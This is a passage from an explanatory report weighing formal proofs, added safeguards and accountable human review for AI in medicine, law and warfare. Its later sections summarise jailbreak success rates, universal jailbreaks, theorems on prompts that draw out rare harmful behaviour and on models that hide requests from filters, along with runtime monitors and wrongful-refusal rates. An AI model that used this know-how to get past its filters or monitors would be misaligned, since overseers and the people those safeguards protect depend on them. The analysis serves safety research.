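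They also compare their plan with the rule that drug companies must prove a medicine's safety before selling it. However, drug regulators rely largely on clinical trials, which are tests. The comparison is a good argument for making developers show that their products are safe, but not for requiring mathematical proof.

More recent proposals leave the neural network unchanged and prove properties of the software around it. *Containment Verification* (2026) treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions and uses an automated tool to prove that the software boundary around it stays safe whatever the model does. The guarantee does not require trust in the model or its training, but it does require trust in the boundary's policy, the tool that checked the proof and a few other components. It also holds only if every effect on the outside world passes through the boundary. If a law firm's drafting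 tool could also reach the court's filing system by a route outside the boundary, the proof would not cover filings sent that way.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach a short certificate to an action, showing that the action satisfies an agreed rule. The recipient can check the certificate without repeating the agent's work, and some versions keep the underlying data secret. For example, a hospital could show an auditor that a dose followed the agreed formula without revealing the patient's record.

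### Rules that conflict

Ethical duties are harder to specify than dose limits because they often conflict. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that current AI agents pursue goals and follow rules in a single decision process. When that process is a neural network, people cannot easily inspect, challenge or verify the rules separately.

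The GRACE design divides the work among three modules. The moral module uses logic to determine which kinds of action are permissible. The decision-making module, which can contain almost any AI agent, pursues the task and proposes an action. The guard blocks that action if it is not of a permissible kind. A moral advisor outside the system, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, corrects mistakes and gives reasons.

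Jahn and colleagues demonstrate the design with an imaginary therapy assistant, which they use only as an illustration and do not recommend as a product. The assistant starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second takes priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private and the patient has made no request, so only the privacy rule applies. The decision-making module cannot alert anyone effectively without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The guard allows this because no private information has leaked.

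The moral advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a reporting rule and ranks it above privacy, the only rule that had applied. In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The reporting rule overrides privacy but conflicts with the rule about the patient's wishes, and the system has not ranked those two. The moral module therefore permits either course and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. In the example, that module proposes a phone call, which the guard might reject if the number did not belong to an emergency service.

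With GRACE, an overseer can see why the assistant stayed silent in the first case and correct that exact reason, which nobody can do by editing a language model's weights. But the system gained the missing rule only after a failure, which is much like patching a model. In the second case, the system left the most serious decision to the unverified module, and the guard would also have allowed the assistant to stay silent. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept programs, one for agents that learn from rewards and one for language models, but they have not yet measured how reliably the full design follows its rules.

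Drechsler and Plump resolve conflicts with a fixed order of priorities. In Formal Raising, each ethical property has a priority number and a test that outputs 1 if an action violates the property and 0 if it does not. For an action *a*, the program counts the violations at each priority level *p*:

*V*ₚ(*a*) = Σ *v*ᵢ(*a*), summed over every property *i* with priority *p*

It then compares two actions at the highest priority level where their violation counts differ, and favors the action with fewer violations at that level. In the main example, an attacker asks where a person is. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50.

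| Action | Violations at 100 (life) | Violations at 50 (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1 | 0 |
| Give false information | 0 | 1 |

The counts first differ at level 100, where the lie has fewer violations, so the program selects the lie. It needs no written exception that permits lying to save a life. The program still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness, which a reviewer can see.

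The same ranking would settle GRACE's second case. Silence endangers life (priority 100), while reporting overrides the patient's autonomy (70) and privacy (40), so the program would report the risk. A hospital that disagreed could change the priorities without changing the program. Designers can also mark a property as hard. The program then rules out any action that violates that property, provided some alternative violates no hard property. If two actions tie at every level, the program flags that it cannot decide, and a person can step in.

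The fixed order makes decisions predictable but can produce bad ones. The demonstration program records only whether an action endangers human life, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a hundred. If the action that endangered one person also involved a lie, and the two actions were otherwise equal, the program would choose to endanger the hundred. Drechsler and Plump suggest that later versions could account for the size of a risk.

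The program also depends on yes-or-no inputs that it does not work out itself, such as whether an action endangers life or involves a lie. In the demonstration, the person who writes the scenario enters them. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the program cannot check whether such entries describe a real conversation correctly. If someone labels a manipulative message as harmless, the program can apply every rule correctly and still approve it.

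### What researchers have proved about ethical choices

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) had already proved results about a program that makes ethical choices. The program, called a consequence engine, is related to Arkin's ethical governor for weapons. It simulates each action open to a robot, scores the harm to everyone involved, and forwards only the least harmful actions.

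Winfield's team had earlier tested a physical version in which a small robot tried to keep other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded every time when one "person" was in danger, but with two in danger it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. To prove properties of the engine, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt it as a program operating on a five-by-five grid, because their method works only with a finite number of situations. They then used a model checker, which examines every possible execution of a program.

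They could not prove that the people never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. They did prove that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that this person had fallen. They also checked how the engine chose among four actions. With □ meaning "always" and B meaning "the engine believes", the property is roughly:

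□ (B selected(*a*₁) ∧ B harms(*a*₁) → B harms(*a*₂) ∧ B harms(*a*₃) ∧ B harms(*a*₄))

The engine will not select an action that it believes would let a person fall unless it believes every other action would too. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), by Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster, applied verification to whole plans. According to Drechsler and Plump's summary, it shows that engineers can verify that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a stated policy. Such an agent never knowingly picks an unethical plan unless no ethical plan is available.

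The word "knowingly" limits the guarantee. A belief here is an entry in the program's memory, and the proof covers only what the program does with its entries, not whether they are true, whether the simulation predicts the right outcome or whether the policy is good. The guarantee also depends on the list of options. If a drone's list always includes holding fire, the drone has a harmless choice in most situations, but if the designers leave that option out, the proof allows the drone to choose the least harmful attack.

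*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) concluded from this early work that full formal verification was unrealistic for complete, complex systems. It expected systems that learn new ethical principles during use to be particularly difficult to verify. Formal verification could still provide some of the evidence, alongside testing.

### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding this approach on a much larger scale through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple directed when it began. According to its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper, a component that checks the AI's actions against such guarantees.

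In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills. He had come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant. ARIA decided instead to expand its open-source toolkit for modelling and proof so that ordinary frontier models could use it.

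ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than giving the public general chat access. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, and it concluded that this had turned out to be wrong.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She confirms that £18 million has moved from machine learning to the toolkit. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As evidence that this can work, she cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems,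 one of them a crewed helicopter.

ARIA's 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack such systems. Even supporters of proof therefore pay for adversarial testing, which can expose false assumptions in a proof. Ammann also warns that the effort required for proofs has historically grown too quickly with the size of the system. She expects AI to reduce this effort, but people will then have to examine the specifications and assumptions more carefully, because most of the remaining trust will depend on them.

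The new plan keeps mathematical proof at the centre of the programme but drops, for now, a second round of physical projects. Those projects might have shown an AI controller working under a guarantee outside the laboratory, which is some of the evidence that would matter most to hospitals. First-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and Ammann lists medical-device controllers among possible later applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

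## The case for relying on accountable people rather than on either technique

Some engineers, lawyers and ethicists think neither technique is enough. The engineers argue that a proof is only as reliable as the description of the world it assumes, and that developers would do better to study directly what could go wrong. The lawyers and ethicists argue that certain decisions should be made by a person who has to answer for them, however well the software performs. Most of these critics would still use testing and proof as aids, but leave the final decision to a commander, lawyer or doctor.

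### What a proof leaves out

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The result did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

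Dickson also points out that a proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money. If such proofs were practical, he argues, companies would already sell machines with them. This is a reasonable argument for doubting that they are practical, though it would be weaker if AI made proofs much easier to produce.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because its supporters must still show that their world model matches the world. He would prefer that they do threat modelling, which means listing the harms that worry them and asking why each would or would not happen. A hospital team might list a wrong weight in the patient's record, a bag loaded at double strength and a second pump giving the same drug. It might then find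 that scanning a barcode on every bag would save more patients than formally verifying the pump's code.

But a list of threats also describes the world, though less formally than a world model does. If nobody thinks of the second pump, both will leave it out.

### The replies from the guaranteed safe AI side

Nora Ammann, now director of ARIA's programme, answered both critics with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She claims that the approach deserves serious investment, but not that it is certain to succeed.

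Ammann answers the objection that a model is not the world by arguing that a model can leave out detail as long as all its claims are true. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. Engineers call this a sound over-approximation. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a whole body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes a much coarser check, only for whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

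This reply answers the demand for an exact model, but it does not explain how anyone knows that the cautious model is true. If a verifier assumes that every patient has at least 30 litres of fluid for a drug to spread through, no proof can show that the next patient has that much. Ammann's own example of a good simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but she notes that the simplification has no certified limit on its error.

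Too much caution can also make a model useless. A drone that treated every unidentified building as a possible hospital would obey the rule by never attacking in a city. A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. That criticism is too sweeping for drug doses and motors, which engineers can measure and bound, but Ammann's reply remains unproven for battlefields and courtrooms.

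Dickson next objects that a proof about the world needs complete data on its starting state. He cites a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Ammann answers that only a model predicting one exact outcome needs such data. Other models can work with ranges, as a verifier does when it uses the smallest amount of fluid a patient might have. This answers the objection when staff know the range, but not if they have opened the wrong patient's record.

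Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and guesswork, since engineers can also prove an upper limit on the chance of failure. She is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept such limits, though each limit is only as reliable as the world model used to prove it. The accusation fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, because they present proof as the only path to control.

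Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to hold at best approximately and for short periods. Ammann's best reply addresses the short periods. She describes a design in which an advanced AI runs the machine and a simpler, more cautious controller stands by. At each step, a checker calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety if the AI kept control a little longer. If it could not, the simple controller takes over. On an infusion pump, each step might last a minute. Each calculation would cover only the next minute or two, but every minute would end in a state from which the pump can recover, so the protection would last as long as the pump runs.

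The design needs a safe fallback. A drone can usually hold its fire, but a pump that stops may harm a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug, and a drafting tool that withholds a brief may make the client miss a deadline. Nothing can recover a weapon after release, so the checker must be able to rule out an unlawful release beforehand.

Ammann relies on the same kind of fallback that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed, for use if a monitor detects that the world model is wrong. The critic in the comments replied that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but any guarantee depends on assumptions that are worth checking during use. The monitor still has to detect the error before harm occurs, and an infusion pump that measures only volume cannot detect that a bag contains the drug at double strength.

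The last objection is that nobody can specify harm. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so even "misinformation" has no exact definition. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues more generally that specifying correct behaviour runs into theoretical limits. One argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Engineers routinely solve many practical cases of NP-complete problems, so this result does not by itself rule out useful checks.

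Ammann replies that a specification can list the states a particular system must avoid without defining harm in general, and that AI tools can help people find gaps in the list. This works for a limit such as a maximum dose. For open-ended language she largely concedes the point, saying that a formal specification of safety for chatbots seems intractable. She recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. Her recommendation therefore excludes most of what a legal drafting tool does, apart from narrow checks such as whether a cited case exists.

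Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably could not make dangerous DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to humans, and said it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark had assumed a body such as a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to refuse everything else. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine does this, but the public's safety would then depend on the board's judgement about which sequences to permit.

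### Why some decisions need a responsible person

The law of armed conflict places its duties on states and commanders. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that states and commanders cannot outsource this responsibility to technology. Before an attack, a commander must verify the target and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. A commander who just adopts a program's answer has not done that weighing, and the program has no legal duty to do it. Assaad and Dorsey add that developers rarely build safeguards for this judgement into their systems, and that building them in is arguably impossible.

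A lawyer who signs a filing or a doctor who signs a prescription can explain the decision to a court and may lose their licence over it, which gives them a reason to take care. Anyone harmed by the decision also knows who is responsible. Retraining a model after a failure may prevent the next one, but it does not give the injured person an explanation or someone to hold to account.

The argument for relying on accountable people is strong for rules that require judgement and much weaker for simple limits. A maximum dose on a pump leaves the doctor free to choose any lower dose, and it can block a mistake such as an extra zero. Punishing a commander does not undo a strike on a hospital. Assaad and Dorsey want engineers to embed legal requirements throughout a system's life wherever technically possible. They also warn that armed forces can change how they use a system after its legal review.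 The US military's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting. A review or proof that covered only the original use would not cover the new one.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a related argument from safety engineering, where safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways. A model alone cannot have this property, because the hazards depend on where and how people use it. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* therefore calls for assessments of specific uses and argues that there are strong grounds for a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide adequate evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* applies the same reasoning to AI in general.

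Khlaaf and Myers West also object that AI companies now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy experts should measure risks and let society decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to set the limit for AI.

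Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. By the same reasoning, a legal drafting tool could invent fewer cases than a careless lawyer and still not be safe enough.

### Whether human review works

An accountable person protects others only by examining the software's output, which gets harder as the output comes faster. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Each person therefore handled a hundred times as much, although some of the saved labour was probably collecting and sorting data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support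 systems like Maven.

People who use these systems may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

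| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the physicians' reasoning scores on those fell by about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. The trial still shows that trained physicians did not reliably correct the software's errors, as a hospital would need them to do.

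Trust may grow when a system is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 1,000 recommended doses, ten of them wrong, and catches errors at the inexperienced readers' rate. About eight wrong doses would reach patients, and the pharmacist would be responsible for all of them.

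Better tools can improve review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 physicians on six cases, with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The improvement came partly from adding another automated check, so physicians could still go wrong if all the models shared an error.

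There is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithmic aversion, or reluctance to rely on software, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. But sceptical reviewers may reject sound advice too, so their distrust does not show that they can detect errors. Soldiers may also behave differently late in a long shift, with hundreds of targets to review, than they do in an experiment.

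### The questions that divide the three views

Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions on which evidence can help:

- How often do added constraints fail, and can anyone establish an upper limit on that rate? If failures are rare even under attack, there is less reason to pay for proofs.
- How much can a runtime enforcer control, given that it can block only the actions that pass through it?
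- Can people write the rule exactly enough for a machine to check? Built-in constraints have a clear advantage where they can. Otherwise someone has to exercise judgement, whether that is a trained model or a person.
- Can the system, or the officer using it, establish the facts in the field, such as whether a building is a hospital?
- How well does the world model fit the people and equipment it describes? Dickson and Ammann disagree mainly about this, and field results would tell more than further argument.
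- Who has the power to remove the constraint? A developer can retrain a model, an administrator may be able to switch off a shield, and a commander can order reviewers to approve targets faster.

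## How often added constraints fail, and whether the rate can be bounded

Published failure rates for added constraints range from several per cent to a few in a million, largely because evaluators count different things. Some count every harmful request that a model answers, which helps a buyer judge everyday reliability. Others count only attacks that work across a whole field of questions, which gives a better indication of what a determined attacker can achieve.

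### Measured failure rates

Anthropic tests its models on single requests that violate its usage policy and counts each harmful response as a failure. Claude Opus 4 failed on 2.73% of these requests, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 1.24%. If Anthropic's margin of error for Opus 4.1 is a 95% interval, it would correspond to about 5,600 independent responses.

Later models have not always done better. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed on 2.16% of harmful requests, compared with 0.73% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter and Opus 4.6 on less than 5%. Anthropic had only just added this category, so the totals are not comparable with those for Opus 4.1. An overall failure rate of about 2% can include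 a rate above 25% on one subject, in this case one that matters to pharmacies.

Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. They count a jailbreak only if it reliably extracts forbidden information about as accurate as an unprotected model would give. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and FAR.AI's more recent attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so the institute's testers might need much longer to find one today.

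Attackers succeed even more often when they can retrain the model. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites a Stanford laboratory's finding that such attacks succeeded 72% of the time against Claude Haiku and 57% against GPT-4o, both older models.

The AI Security Institute also found safeguards much easier to break outside biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. None of these figures covers the duties of soldiers, lawyers and doctors, but the finding is discouraging for safeguards meant to uphold those duties.

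### What a clean test record can support

If a hospital tests a prescribing assistant on *n* independent cases and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to be supported | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial per second | Failures at that rate with 10,000 questions a day |
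|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 10 a day |
| One in a million | 3 million | 35 days | One every 100 days |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | One every 274 years |

Even a perfect score on 5,600 requests would therefore support only a failure rate below about one in 1,900. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Anthropic's final classifier system had one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which would put the upper bound at about one in 42,000 if the attempts were independent.

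Deciding whether each answer was a failure is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because developers can run many trials at once. If the graders overlook half of all failures, the hospital needs twice as many trials. If they wrongly flag one good answer in a thousand, three million trials produce about 3,000 false alarms for experts to check.

### When the trials are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial is a separate random draw from the questions the system will later receive. Attempts in a bounty programme don't fit this assumption, because one participant may try hundreds of variations on the same idea, which together can provide little more information than a single attempt.

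Attackers also choose their inputs. Before anyone discovers a universal jailbreak, one attempt in a million might succeed. Afterwards, anyone who has it can succeed almost every time until the developers fix the system.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, express the problem as a lower limit on expected loss. If a fraction α of uses come from an adversary, who gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ, then:

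expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in 100,000 is hostile, half of the hostile uses succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, or $50,000 a day for a service used 10,000 times a day, even if the filter never makes a mistake with an honest user.

Even without an attacker, a failure rate measured in testing may no longer hold when the system is put to a different use. If 5% of test questions concern controlled drugs, and the system fails on 25% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 2.2%. If a pain clinic then uses the same system and half of its questions concern controlled drugs, the rate rises to 13%. The rate could also rise if a law firm tested a drafting tool on contract disputes and then used it for immigration appeals.

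### What the impossibility theorems prove

Most of the theorems that seem to rule out reliable filters prove that, under certain assumptions, some input will make the filter fail. They don't show how often a doctor or lawyer would encounter such an input.

In June 2026, NIST announced Vassilev's result as a proof that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument concerns statements of the form "every program that prints this forbidden prompt is longer than *n* bits". Such a statement is true of some prompts because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer.

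A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, then print the prompt. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. If it ever printed a prompt, a short program would have printed something that supposedly only long programs can print. The search therefore never succeeds, and the true statements have no proof that the checker can verify.

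The theorem is narrower than the announcement implies. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is finite, and no prompt evades it. Vassilev does not prove that the theorem implies his claim that, for any policy, some prompt evades it. His informal argument from the ambiguity of language is more persuasive, and the AI Security Institute's results support it.

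Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length, which is what real models accept. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, and he counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker cannot verify that statement. This does not show that an unprovable truth exists.

Amer and colleagues describe the limits of filters more carefully. They call a policy decidable if an algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether an output breaks it. If a model can produce every possible string of text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and no allowed ones exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not. Applying the second ban perfectly would require predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm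 can do.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers greater than 2 in turn and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since the eighteenth century.

For undecidable policies, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, but those outputs may hardly ever occur. Amer and colleagues show that the average error can be as small as anyone likes. For example, a filter can use a finite list of outputs that covers 99.99% of use, let through the permitted ones and block everything else. This filter never passes a forbidden output and wrongly blocks less than 0.01% of use. Building it requires knowing which outputs on the list are permitted, however, and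 no single algorithm can work this out for every list.

Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the difficult cases come mostly from adversaries rather than typical programs. Random programs may not resemble those AI agents write, so this is only weak evidence about how often agents would produce one.

### Rare behaviours and hidden requests

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, which has a small weight α before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt can shift the weight towards the ill-behaved part. They prove that some prompt will bring the model's behaviour within ε of that part's on a scale from −1 to +1, and that its length in sentences need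 be only:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here β measures how easily text distinguishes the two parts. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) could lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With β at 10 and ε at 0.1, an ill-behaved part with a weight α of about one in 66 million gives a prompt length of 2.2 sentences. Making that part 160,000 times rarer raises the length only to 3.4 sentences. Training can therefore make a behaviour extremely rare in ordinary use without making it much harder for an attacker to produce.

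Taking the best of several answers adds little protection under the same assumptions. With 100 candidate answers, the formula gains a term of ln 100, which adds about half a sentence when β is 10. A standing instruction to behave well helps more, because the guaranteed length of the misleading prompt grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

An extension of the theorem shows not only that such prompts exist but that those produced by the method in the proof succeed with high probability. That probability applies to someone using the method, not to ordinary use such as a nurse asking about a dose. The result also depends on whether real models divide into two such parts. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts from a model, so they trained substitutes and found that the results roughly matched their theory. The theorem covers only the model itself, not a separate filter that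 can withhold the model's answer.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can be constructed for which no separate, much faster prompt filter can distinguish prompts that carry hidden requests from innocent ones. The main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that take a set amount of computing to open. The constructed model can open these puzzles and act on the contents.

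They prove a similar result for outputs. For any model, they can construct another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result requires harm that is extremely hard to compute. This could include a business plan whose damage appears only years later, but not an overdose that software can detect by comparing two numbers.

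Ball and colleagues concede that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that flaws in cryptography often look contrived until someone exploits them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts. A hospital has little reason to think its supplier built such a model, but an army has more reason to worry if it buys from a supplier it does not trust.

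Designers can also build systems that the main theorem does not cover. The theorem assumes that innocent prompts vary widely, so it does not apply to a tool that accepts only choices from a short menu. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, whereas Anthropic's probes read the model's internal numbers. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, but their theorems show only that such filters cannot make every possible model safe. The theorems do not establish how well a filter works on a particular model.

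### Rules about actions

The limits on judging language do not automatically apply to a monitor that checks actions. Amer and colleagues prove that if a rule names a set of forbidden actions, a monitor can block all of them and nothing else, provided it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. A dose limit on an infusion pump is a rule of this kind.

The list must contain actions rather than programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. A pump, by contrast, has a fixed set of commands. Young argues that any specification of a vague concept such as harm is incomplete, and develops a framework for limits that hardware enforces whatever the software does.

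If the harm lies in an action's content, though, the enforcer still has to judge that content. It can easily block the action "submit filing", but blocking honest filings along with misleading ones would make a drafting tool useless. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can perfectly enforce a policy on text if the policy is undecidable. Checking that every cited case appears in a register avoids this problem, because searching a finite list always gives an answer.

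### Making attacks expensive

Defenders of added constraints can accept all these theorems and still argue that safeguards need only make misuse take more effort than it is worth. The AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one, and more than seven hours in the other. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

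The delay can help even if attackers eventually succeed. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most malicious users cannot yet get it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. Strong safeguards on the leading systems lengthen the period, although other developers will eventually build equally capable systems more cheaply.

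Seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour costs $1,400. That might deter a casual attacker, but not a criminal gang or an enemy state. The attacker pays only once and can share the result, so the cost of each misuse depends on how quickly developers find and repair the weakness. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Buyers therefore cannot rely on the next model to be safer just because it is more capable, and defences will need continued funding.

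The argument about cost applies only to deliberate attempts to cause a failure. To guard against accidental errors, a hospital needs a low measured failure rate on questions like its own, and it can add an enforcer for rules such as maximum doses.

### The cost of wrongful refusals

Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6, but it also answered more of the harmful ones. Anthropic reports the opposite trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

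Harmful requests are rare in most workplaces, so wrongful refusals can outnumber useful ones. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter refuses every malicious request and 0.71% of the rest, about 71 of every 72 refusals affect honest users. In a hospital, some of those users may be asking about lethal doses in order to avoid them.

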